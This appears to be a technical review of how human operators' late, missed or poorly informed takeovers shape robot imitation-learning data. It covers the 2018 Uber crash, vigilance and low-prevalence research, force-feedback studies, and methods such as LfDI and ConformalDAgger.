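*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives operators more exact instructions, but only for what to do after they take over. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar state and then completes the current part of the task. The run ends there, so that later parts of the task don't start from states that the operator helped create. A heat map on the screen shows operators where to return by marking the places the grippers visited during the original demonstrations.

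The rules considerably changed what people recorded. Without them, operators mostly pushed the task forward from the bad state and rarely backed up to try again. On a shirt-hanging task, the new method succeeded in 78.3% of trials after 5 hours of data collection, while an earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The new method also did better than Hu and colleagues' own version of HG-DAgger. In a simulated assembly task, they isolated the rule about ending the run and found that it gave better results than letting the robot continue.

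The paper is less consistent about when operators take over. In the abstract, they step in "when failure appears imminent", which would suit B. In the introduction, they step in as soon as the robot "begins to deviate from the expected course", which is closer to A.

The timing matters more when each takeover ends the run. Hanging a shirt has five parts. If an operator takes over in 10% of attempts at each part, about 66% of runs reach the last part. If a more cautious operator takes over in 30%, only 24% do. The cautious operator would supply much less data about the end of the task, even if they followed both rules perfectly.

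### Labels and weights for operators

Another option is to keep both operators' examples and give the policy a label for who supplied each one. A's examples of pulling back at 12 cm would then no longer conflict with B's examples of continuing, and the developer could run the policy with A's label. But A's data contain no examples at 4 cm, so the policy would have to apply B's corrections there while otherwise behaving like A. We can't determine from this example whether it would.

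Physical Intelligence's $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) uses a related label that describes the quality of an action instead of identifying the operator. The model receives the words "Advantage: positive" with actions that a learned value function rates well and "Advantage: negative" with the others. Training sometimes omits the label, so the policy can run with or without it. Operator names could be given to the model in the same way. The design shows that this kind of input is practical, but not that it would reconcile operators' different thresholds.

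If each operator works in a different room, as in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the operator label also identifies the room. Choosing one operator's label might then make the policy behave as though it were in that operator's room.

In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, the training program labels every human correction positive instead of using the value function's rating. The paper calls this reasonable if experts always correct well. The corrections in *Q-OIL* were often poor, however, and labeling every correction positive gives a clumsy operator's mistakes the same label as a skilled operator's good corrections.

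Weighting operators by reliability might help, but a single score for each person would be misleading. As a benchmark for its policies, *Learning from Fleet Experience* had six people each attempt every task 20 times by remote control. One person succeeded at all 20 attempts to arrange flowers but only 5 attempts to package a phone. Another succeeded 12 times with the flowers and 19 times with the phone. These scores also measure skill at doing the task, and in RLIF's walking simulation that skill mattered less than recognizing trouble.

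Weights also cannot supply missing examples. Counting A's examples three times would raise the share of pulling back at 12 cm from 70% to 87.5%, but the only examples at 8 cm would still be B's, which show the robot continuing. Weighting operators by how often they agree with their colleagues could even make blind spots worse, because it would reduce the weight of the one operator who notices a hazard that everyone else misses.

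*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticizes existing methods for treating every step alike, including in successful runs that needed a correction. Working out which steps deserve credit would address this, but it wouldn't settle which operator to trust.

### When the operator changes

Instead of pooling operators, a system can try to detect when the expert's behavior changes. ConformalDAgger, the method by Zhao and colleagues that updates its uncertainty while the robot works, predicts a range for the expert's next action. It adjusts the width of that range, $q_t$, whenever the expert acts:

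$$q_{t+1}-q_t=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,\gamma_t/p_t & \text{if the expert's action falls outside the range}\\ -\alpha\,\gamma_t/p_t & \text{if it falls inside}\\ 0 & \text{if the expert does not act}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the expert acts, $\gamma_t$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of actions outside the range. With $\alpha=0.1$ and fixed values of $\gamma_t$ and $p_t$, one action outside the range widens it as much as nine actions inside narrow it. When the range gets wide enough, the robot asks for help.

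In the fifth round of training on a simulated task, the expert switched to a new goal for a cup. The expert's share of control rose from about 20% to 60% in that round, compared with about 30% for EnsembleDAgger, and the policy learned the new goal faster. In the wiping test on a real arm, the robot asked for more help after the person switched to a zigzag, and it learned a clearer zigzag than with EnsembleDAgger.

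Both tests changed how the expert performed the task, not when they chose to take over. To imitate voluntary takeovers, the interface in the real test prompted the person at random moments 20% of the time. If B replaced A in the glass example and simply waited longer, B would not act between 12 cm and 4 cm, so the range wouldn't change there.

If the robot asked B for an action at 12 cm and B kept moving toward the edge, the method would count this as a surprise, and the robot would ask for more help and learn to keep moving too. The method adapts to the current operator, whether or not that person's judgment is better than the previous operator's. Zhao and colleagues trained only on the most recent examples, 300 in the simulation and 6,000 on the real arm, so after enough time with B, the training data would no longer include A's corrections from 12 cm.

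## Inattentive and late operators

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) reported that she was outside a crosswalk and that the car's software did not recognize her as a pedestrian. The car's operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she did not look up until about a second before the impact. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera pointed at the operator.

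| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself at about 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
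| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Stops driving itself when she steers | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of Herzberg's movement, so it did not predict in time that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms, and they relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. They had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

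The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. This estimate seems cautious, because it appears to ignore that a car covers less ground while braking. Allowing for that would add about a second.

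Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one at the wheel and one noting unusual events on a laptop. It then gave the driver both jobs, with a tablet for the notes, and this allowed the company to run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's supervisors could check on operators by watching the camera recordings but rarely did. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her an award for her overall performance in late 2017.

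The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the software in control. She could respond quickly when prompted. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that it was about to stop driving itself, and she took control three seconds later.

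The crash is evidence about operators' attention. The investigation did not examine a policy trained on data from the drive, so any claim about what such a policy would learn is an inference. The operator took over 0.02 seconds before impact, which is less than one time step at 20 commands a second, so the log would contain no example of avoiding the collision. A method that discards the last two seconds before each takeover would still treat the first 3.6 seconds after the car detected Herzberg as acceptable driving.

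### Attention over a long watch

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch for them. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of research on this decline, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that it appeared reliably in Mackworth's work after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15% drop in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe a task in which the decline appears within three minutes. People watch a stream of images and respond to the few that stay on the screen a third of a second longer than the rest.

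Psychologists disagree about what declines. They often analyze the problem with signal detection theory, which uses two measures. If $H$ is the share of hazards that a person responds to and $F$ is the share of harmless situations that they also respond to, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the person tells hazards from harmless situations. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence they need before they respond, much like a takeover threshold.

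Suppose an operator at first responds to 80% of hazards and 5% of harmless situations, and later responds to only 60% of hazards. The table shows how three possible causes of the drop would change the rate of unneeded takeovers.

| Why the operator misses more hazards | Harmless situations that prompt a takeover |
|---|---|
| Needs more evidence before taking over | 1.3% |
| Looks away a quarter of the time | 3.8% |
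| Tells hazards from harmless situations less well | 14.5% |

Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that the share of hazards detected can't show whether someone has a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity, and that many standard tasks produce too few false alarms to tell the two apart. Takeover logs have the same problem, and they also don't usually show which takeovers were unnecessary.

The experimental evidence is mixed. According to Klein and Feltmate, reviews in the 1970s mostly found that people became stricter during a watch. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found a fairly large average loss of sensitivity, 0.71 on a standardized scale. Researchers have since challenged that result too, partly because people may stop looking. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as a central open question after more than 75 years.

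Lapses unrelated to the danger, like operator C's in the glass example, remove corrections from the training data fairly evenly, whereas a stricter criterion for intervening mainly removes corrections for milder or less obvious problems.

Operators may not get worse at noticing some robot failures as a shift goes on. In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't fall during a watch if the signals are not brief. A robot jammed against a wall stays jammed, so an inattentive operator will probably notice eventually and correct it, having only lost time. Operators are more likely to miss the chance to correct failures that pass quickly, such as an arm clipping a mug on its way to a bin.

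### Rare failures

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In the best-known experiment, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare (a standardized difference of 1.80), with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

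Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, studied a task closer to supervising a car. They reanalyzed five online experiments in which licensed drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each one called for an immediate response. Another 48 drivers had rated each clip's danger from 0 to 1. In the main experiment, hazards made up either 50% or 4% of the clips, and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. When hazards were rare, the danger rating at which participants were equally likely to answer "hazard" or "no hazard" was 0.30 higher, which comes close to directly measuring a shift in the threshold for taking over.

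Even among the most dangerous quarter of the hazards, participants missed at least twice the share when hazards were rare, an increase of 12 percentage points. In another of the experiments, telling half the participants about the effect beforehand made no difference.

If a policy learns well, its failures become rare. The table applies the miss rates from the best-known experiment to 1,000 runs early in training and 1,000 late in training.

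| Runs with a failure | Failures | Miss rate | Corrections | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

Corrections drop mostly because there are fewer failures. Even if the miss rate had stayed at 7%, there would be only about nine corrections late in training. But the log now contains 43 missed failures for every 100 corrections, up from 8 earlier, so a method that imitates uncorrected steps would receive much more contradictory evidence about the remaining failures. Each correction also matters more now, because the remaining failures are the ones the policy hasn't yet learned to avoid.

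When operators miss a growing share of failures, a developer who measures progress by counting takeovers would also overestimate how much the policy has improved. In the table, failures become 50 times as rare, but takeovers become 66 times as rare.

### Whether the effect carries over to robots

None of these search experiments involved supervising a robot, and the most relevant robot study found the opposite pattern. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues with the colored shapes, people missed fewer failures when the arm was more competent. But even that arm failed in one trial out of four, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only 1% of trials fail.

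The size of the shift also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they were right. Without feedback, Song and Wolfe found a shift of 0.13 instead of 0.30. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, the effect reverses, and when a category becomes rare, people begin to count milder cases as members of it. An operator who did this would correct smaller and smaller faults as the policy improved.

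Robot operators probably get the kind of feedback that makes people stricter. They usually see the robot succeed when they let it continue, which confirms that they were right not to step in, but they seldom find out whether they needed to take over when they did. This is a guess and would be worth testing directly.

Part of the laboratory effect may come from pressing keys. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "absent" can get into the habit of answering too quickly. When drivers in the road experiments could correct their answers, misses for the most dangerous hazards increased by only 6 points, and the increase was no longer statistically reliable. An operator doesn't press anything to let a robot continue, so this part of the effect shouldn't apply to operators.

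Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of rarity's effect on accuracy. But the evidence is mixed. For displays that contained a target, one comparison favored a model in which rarity affected neither mind wandering nor accuracy, and each person in the rare-target group answered the question after only about 36 such displays.

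The size of the effect is also uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and they lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Earlier studies with radiologists gave mixed results. Operators probably miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, but the increase from 7% to 30% is a poor guide to how much larger.

Developers could try to counter the effect by mixing planned failures into a session, which would also show how many the operator misses. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, short blocks with frequent targets and feedback made people less strict about what they reported as a target in the blocks that followed. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect has been hard to reduce.

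### Learning from late takeovers

An operator who notices a failure may still respond late. Zhu and colleagues measure delay by the error threshold $\alpha$ introduced earlier, not in seconds. The operator takes over at time $t$ if

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha$$

Here $c^*$ is how bad the operator judges each action to be, and $w$ is again the number of steps they look back. One serious mistake can exceed $\alpha$ at once, while small mistakes have to add up.

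Suppose a car starts drifting out of its lane, moving 5 cm farther from the center with every step. Each of these steps carries a penalty of 1.

| | Focused operator, $\alpha=5$ | Distracted operator, $\alpha=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bad steps before the takeover | 6 | 21 |
| Distance from the center at the takeover | 30 cm | 105 cm |
| Bad steps left after discarding the last 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Correction for drifting outward at 30 cm | Yes | No |

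The distracted operator also steers through the point 30 cm from the center on the way back, but by then the car is heading toward the center. So the log has no example of what to do at 30 cm when the car is still drifting outward. The six bad steps left in the data are the first six, where the error began. A policy that imitates this log would learn to start drifting and then to steer back about a meter from the center.

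An operator who judges only recent actions can also miss slow errors. If $w$ is 30 and each step adds only 0.15, the total within the window never exceeds 4.65, so even the focused operator never takes over. A real operator would presumably notice the growing distance.

The method of Zhu and colleagues, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), tries to work out which earlier actions led to the takeover. It trains a cost function $c(s,a)$ to rank a stretch that ended in a takeover as worse than a comparable one that didn't. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the total learned costs of the two stretches, the model's probability that stretch $i$ is worse is

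$$P(i\text{ worse than }j)=\frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

A difference of 2 in total cost gives a probability of 88%. Because the comparison uses totals, the method doesn't have to treat every action before a takeover as equally bad. Actions that also appear in many uneventful stretches should end up with a low cost.

The researchers also add random noise to the operator's actions and train the cost function to match the size of the noise. Without this step, cars crashed or left the road in 99% of highway runs. They then retrain the policy to imitate the corrections and to choose low-cost actions in every recorded state. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the start of an error even though no correction shows how.

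People supervised simulated cars on a highway, at a roundabout and during a left turn across traffic. The table shows how often the trained policies crashed or left their part of the road. Expert Intervention Learning is Spencer and colleagues' method, described earlier.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
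| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, Expert Intervention Learning produced the fastest cars, but every run ended with the car crashing or leaving the road. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that driving is good whenever the operator doesn't correct it, which is false when operators take over late. LfDI's advantage was much smaller on the left turn, where it completed the task no more often than HG-DAgger.

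LfDI also had an advantage in the highway comparison because it learned from additional runs that nobody supervised, in which every crash automatically received the highest delay rating. Without those runs, its failure rate was 50%, still well below HG-DAgger's. The paper doesn't state how many people supplied the takeovers, so the results could depend on one or two operators' habits.

A separate test isolated the effect of delay. A simulated humanoid learned to walk with a program as the operator, because people can't control so many joints. With equal amounts of operator data, HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. Runs ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low delay. This is good evidence that late takeovers make worse training data, at least when the operator is otherwise competent. LfDI scored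 3,863 with high-delay data, recovering about 60% of the reward HG-DAgger lost between low and high delay, although scores varied considerably.

With human operators, LfDI relies on people recognizing afterward how late they intervened. Someone who missed a failure entirely, because they looked away or didn't recognize the danger, can't rate it. If the failure ended in a crash, the highest rating can be assigned automatically from the log. But if the robot got through by luck, that stretch counts as uneventful driving, and the cost function is trained to treat those actions as safe.

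## Hazards that operators cannot sense or do not recognise

Operator D in the glass example watches every approach and never steps in, although the glass falls each time. Even an attentive, quick person could behave this way. The edge of the table might be outside the camera view, so D has no sign of the danger. D might see the edge and a wet patch beside it, but not know that a glass slides on a wet surface. Or D might know all this but wrongly believe that the arm can stop in time. In each case, the risk D perceives stays below D's takeover threshold, and watching more closely wouldn't raise it.

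### Forces that operators can't feel

A video link does not convey pressure, heat or strain. Many operators steer a robot arm by moving a smaller "leader" arm, and *FACTR* (2025) notes that such systems often lack force feedback. An operator may know that an object is fragile but have little idea how hard the robot is gripping it.

*RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) compared operators with and without touch feedback on a simulated packing task. Operators used a handheld copy of the robot's gripper to put a light bulb or a heavy transformer block into a box. With touch feedback, a small motor locked the handle when the simulated gripper met the object, and any further squeezing set the grip force. Without touch feedback, operators controlled the gripper's width and judged the grip by eye. The researchers counted the bulb as broken if the grip force exceeded 10 newtons (N), about the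 weight of a liter of water. They ran each trained policy 100 times per object.

| Object | Touch feedback | Average force in demonstrations | Average force in the policy's runs | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb | Yes | 5.66 N | 5.42 N | 94% |
| Bulb | No | 18.46 N | Not reported | 0% |
| Block | Yes | 22.82 N | 19.86 N | 97% |
| Block | No | 15.83 N | 13.67 N | 99% |

Without feedback, operators gripped the bulb more than three times as hard as they did with it, and slightly harder than they gripped the block. The policy trained on those demonstrations broke the bulb every time. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of touch, because turning off the feedback also switched operators from controlling force to controlling width.

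In *PACE*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, in which the same operator inserted a two-pin plug with the same device and only the force feedback changed. Without feedback, the average peak force rose from 10.0 N to 16.7 N and the standard deviation from 2.2 N to 7.1 N, so some insertions must have been much rougher than others. Policies trained on demonstrations recorded with feedback inserted the plug in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 21 of 30 for those trained on demonstrations recorded without it. For a simpler type of policy, the figures were 17 and 7. On the other four insertion tasks, fewer than 30% of remote-control attempts succeeded without feedback, so the researchers didn't try to collect full datasets for them.

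Surgery provides evidence from many more people. Bergholz, Ferle and Weber (2023), in *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators*, combined 56 studies with 768 participants. They expressed each result as a standardized difference:

$$g=\left(1-\frac{3}{4\,df-1}\right)\frac{\bar x_{\text{without}}-\bar x_{\text{with}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average force with or without feedback, $s$ is the standard deviation, and the first factor uses the degrees of freedom, $df$, to correct for small samples. Feedback reduced average force by 0.83 on this scale and peak force by 0.69. If forces are normally distributed, 0.83 means the average force without feedback is higher than about 80% of the forces with it.

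The benefit fell with experience, from 0.98 for people with no surgical training to 0.68 for novices with medical training and 0.15 for experts (interval −0.18 to 0.47). Bergholz and colleagues think that long practice partly makes up for the missing sense of touch, and some surgeons can apparently judge force from how tissue deforms. The expert figure comes from only ten comparisons, so a modest benefit remains possible. Practice also can't help much with objects that hardly deform before they break, such as glass bulbs.

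None of these studies measured takeovers, so applying their results to takeovers is an inference. Someone watching a policy pack a bulb is not squeezing a handle, and the movement looks normal until the glass cracks. That person would probably correct a crushing grip even less often than the operators in the packing task avoided one.

A lack of touch feedback can affect the data even when the operator seems to manage without it. In *ACE-F* (2025), people lifted a simulated object about equally well with and without force feedback, but the policy trained on demonstrations with feedback did significantly better. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that people could feel the gripper touch the table and so knew when to close it, which made them slightly faster.

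The policy needs force data too. Avdiu and colleagues also recorded demonstrations by hand with no robot present, so people felt every contact directly. A policy that used the recorded forces pushed a gear fully into place in 20 of 20 attempts, while one trained only on the recorded movements and camera images succeeded in 7. The second policy often got the gear onto its peg and then let go without pressing it down.

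### Objects outside the view

Cameras can miss whole objects as well as forces. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes an operator with a limited view steering a humanoid robot toward one of two neighboring switches, using commands that may arrive late. The robot stands in a slightly different place on each visit, so a one-time calibration can't determine where the wrong switch will be. The researchers' program overrides unsafe commands. Once it has stopped the arm from moving toward the wrong switch, the operator can't restart that motion just by holding the same command.

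The program relies on the robot's depth camera, which can also miss obstacles. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports that, in tests, a park-cleaning robot's vision system failed to detect the leg of a charcoal grill. If an obstacle appears neither on the operator's screen nor in the robot's sensor data, the log may contain no sign of it until the robot hits it.

### Visible cues with an unknown meaning

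Researchers have studied unrecognized hazards most thoroughly in drivers. In a typical hazard-perception test, people watch traffic filmed from the driver's seat and respond when they expect a conflict. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers’ hazard perception* describes a version with 30 clips, in which people click on the road user who is about to cause a conflict and are scored on their average response time. Scores on an earlier set of these clips predicted how often people braked heavily in everyday driving, so the test seems to measure something relevant to real driving.

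Gharib and colleagues found a gap in response times between new and experienced drivers, but this result is less general than it looks. Their significance test has 68 degrees of freedom, which fits a comparison of 35 clips per group rather than of 31 people. The test therefore shows that the gap was consistent across clips, but it doesn't account for differences between individual drivers.

Psychologists also disagree about what response times measure. Someone may respond late because they looked in the wrong place, because they saw the cue and didn't know what it meant, or because they understood it and considered the risk acceptable. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* reports a link between risk ratings and response times, so a slow response may reflect a high threshold for calling something risky rather than a failure to recognise the hazard.

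*Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* tries to separate drivers' ability to predict a hazard from their judgment of whether its risk is acceptable. The researchers stopped each of 36 clips, blacked out the screen and asked 54 novice and 47 experienced drivers "What happens next?" A driver who considers a risk acceptable can still answer correctly. The researchers wanted such a test because response times may not separate novices from experienced drivers in countries where people meet hazards often. Perhaps novices there learn quickly, or experienced drivers get used to danger and stop responding to it. Response times alone can't distinguish these explanations.

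A developer could adapt the method for robot operators by stopping a recording just before a failure and asking them what will happen next. An operator who predicts that the glass will fall needs a different threshold, while one who expects it to stay on the table needs to learn what the cue means. No study in this report has tried this with operators.

Such tests can also miss hazards, because someone has to decide in advance what counts as one. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns* describes the usual scoring window, which opens when the hazard starts to emerge and closes when braking or swerving could no longer prevent a collision. A traffic police officer and a safety expert helped the researchers set these windows. Participants earn no points for spotting a danger that the experts overlooked. In the tunnel experiment, most people failed to correct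 a wrong turn, and the researchers could measure this only because they knew the map.

### Misjudging what the robot can do

An operator who understands the surroundings can still misjudge what the robot can do. In another experiment by Avdiu and colleagues, five people with little experience of remote control moved a box using the handheld gripper, with no robot present. Copying their movements would have pushed one of the intended robot's joints past its limit in 16 of 50 recordings, and would have required a joint to move too fast in 29.

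When a headset showed the same people a virtual robot following their hand, these numbers fell to 3 and 11. The headset also helped them start each recording from the same position, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the experiment shows how easily people ask for movements a robot can't make. An operator with the same misconception might let a policy reach too far, expecting it to recover. McPherson and colleagues excluded such operators from their study of safety boundaries.

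Showing operators the robot's limits doesn't guarantee better training data, because a movement can be well within those limits and still be a poor example of the task. In one task in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), touch feedback alone produced the demonstrations the robot could follow most easily. But the resulting policy succeeded less often than policies trained on demonstrations given with visual feedback or with both kinds.

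### Why retraining doesn't remove these hazards

Retraining usually fixes a mistake because an operator has shown the policy what to do instead. If nobody takes over, the only new examples come from the policy itself. Suppose a share $h$ of the $N$ examples for some state show a harmful action, and the policy reproduces that share in $n$ new examples. A method that imitates uncorrected steps then trains on a share of

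$$\frac{hN+hn}{N+n}=h$$

Collecting more data does not help when operators miss a hazard. Training only on corrections and demonstrations avoids copying the harmful actions in the new data, but it adds no better actions to learn from. RLIF gives every uncorrected step a reward of 0, the highest it offers, so the reward does not penalise harmful actions that operators leave uncorrected.

Keeping only successful runs can make matters worse, because a harmful action may help the robot finish the task. A crushing grip, for instance, is less likely to drop the object. If $s_h$ and $s_g$ are the success rates of a harmful and a gentle grip, and each round trains only on the previous round's successes, then after $i$ rounds

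$$\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}=\frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\left(\frac{s_h}{s_g}\right)^i$$

If the harmful grip succeeds 95% of the time and the other grip 80%, a policy that starts by using them equally often would use the harmful grip 70% of the time after five rounds and 85% after ten. This calculation is only an illustration and assumes that the policy copies its data exactly, but it shows how success labels can reinforce a hazard that nobody noticed.

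Labels can also reveal a hazard if they record the harm. In the packing task, the simulator measured grip force, so a bulb that reached the box after a grip of 18 N counted as a failure. If the researchers had checked only whether the bulb arrived, the same policy might have looked excellent.

Automatic labels often depend on cameras. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a robot's tasks and checks its progress. The model now judges success from continuous video instead of still images, to catch spills, slips and misalignments. This should reveal many failures that a picture of the final scene would miss. But grip force and temperature mostly don't appear in video, so a label based on video alone would have the same limitation as an operator who cannot sense them.

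Some of these hazards eventually become visible. If the bulb shatters, an operator may work out why and start correcting the grip. Delayed damage is harder to trace, since a hairline crack or a worn joint may go unnoticed until long after the run that caused it was labelled a success.

### Reading danger from careful behavior

Operators sometimes show that they sense danger by acting more cautiously, even when there is no automated system to take over from. For example, they may steer a robot more slowly when someone is standing nearby. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) proposes using such behavior to infer which outcomes would be catastrophic.

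Their proposal extends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person values from their actions. The standard method has trouble estimating how severe a hazard is. If someone walks around both a puddle and a cliff edge, their route doesn't show that one is far worse than the other. But they would probably step more carefully near the cliff.

The researchers tested this in a simple game on a grid of four by six squares, with a cliff along one side. A player chooses a direction and a level of care, $c$. The piece moves as intended with probability $1-2^{-c}$ and otherwise moves at random, and each level of care costs points. In a simplified version with a single move, let $k$ be the cost per level, $q$ the chance that a random move goes over the cliff, and $L$ the loss from falling. The player's expected cost is

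$$kc+2^{-c}qL$$

and the best level of care is

$$c^*=\log_2\frac{qL\ln 2}{k}$$

Every extra level of care therefore implies a loss twice as large. If $q$ is the same, someone who uses level 10 near the cliff and level 5 near a puddle treats the fall as 32 times as bad as the puddle. The estimate is also fragile, because misreading the person's care by one level doubles or halves the inferred loss.

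The researchers' full method recovered the severity of the fall both from 100 runs by a computer that played perfectly and from ten runs by one of the researchers, who held down a key for longer to take more care. The estimates from the researcher's runs varied considerably. A standard method without levels of care found the cliff from 10,000 runs but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. That test also used a different learning algorithm and no random moves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of measuring care.

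The player knew where the cliff was. In the formula, $q$ has to be the player's own estimate of the chance. If they believe it is zero, they have no reason to take care, and the method would infer that there is no danger. Hanslope and Aitchison describe the signal as showing when an operator "believes there is a risk". The signal can help distinguish serious dangers from minor ones when operators recognize them, but it can't reveal a force they don't feel or a cue they don't understand.

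Applying the idea to robots would raise two further problems. First, the researchers suggest using speed as a sign of care, but people also slow down for other reasons. In the experiment by Avdiu and colleagues, people who wore the headset moved more slowly, apparently to let the virtual robot catch up. Second, an operator who lets a policy continue isn't steering, so there are no movements to analyse. The method could use demonstrations and corrections, but not the long stretches between takeovers, where an unrecognised hazard would occur.

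### Force and temperature limits

A sensor with a fixed limit can flag a hazard even when the operator doesn't notice it, and this doesn't always require special equipment. When Chen and colleagues replaced the touch sensor on their plug-inserting arm with readings of the electric current in its joints, success on two tasks fell only from 93.3% to 88.3%. Many robots could probably use such readings to detect excessive force.

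Choosing the limit is harder because it has to depend on the object and the stage of the task. In the packing task, a limit of 10 N would protect the bulb but might let the block slip, since even the gentler policy gripped the block with an average of 13.67 N. An Ethernet plug needs a sustained push to get past its latch, so a rising force may mean that the insertion is going well or that the plug has jammed. Someone therefore has to understand the hazard before setting the limit.

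Limits that protect people are better established. According to *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, a blog post, the 2025 revision of the main international standard for industrial robots absorbed most of the earlier rules on limiting force and keeping a safe distance. These rules cover dangers that engineers already know how to measure, so a robot could hand a child a bottle of pills without exceeding any force limit.

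Enforcing temperature limits requires a thermometer or a thermal camera, because a hot pan that isn't steaming looks like a cold one. The sensor also has to be reliable enough to be trusted to stop the robot. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the ability of the company's models to detect people nearby is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The researchers in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* tested both the bumper and the camera on a library robot, but only the bumper had a safety function, and a bumper, though dependable, detects an obstacle only on contact.

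### Accident records

Accident records can reveal hazards that nobody thought to measure. The investigation of the Uber crash uncovered the flaw in how the software tracked Herzberg, which no takeover log would have shown. *Robot hazards* (2018) traces deaths caused by robots back to 1979, when one killed a worker in Michigan, whose family later won a $10 million lawsuit against its manufacturer.

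The same source describes deaths and severe injuries as the hardest effects for companies to hide, so milder accidents and near misses are probably underrepresented. A hazard that operators always prevent from causing an accident would also be missing, although the takeover log should contain it. A count of accidents doesn't give their rate unless someone also recorded how long the robots were working. Records of accidents caused by AI-controlled robots are scarce, and Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* that waiting for more of them would mean great harm to people.

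### Safety tests built from injury reports

Jindal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, based their ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark on reports of ordinary injuries, which a US system collects from about 100 hospital emergency departments. In one report, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A language model turns the reports into short scenarios with possible actions, and a second program can critique the drafts. A video generator then turns some scenarios into clips of five to ten seconds. The benchmark has 319 text scenarios, 287 videos, and 164 images, each paired with a stated limit on the robot, such as the weight it can lift.

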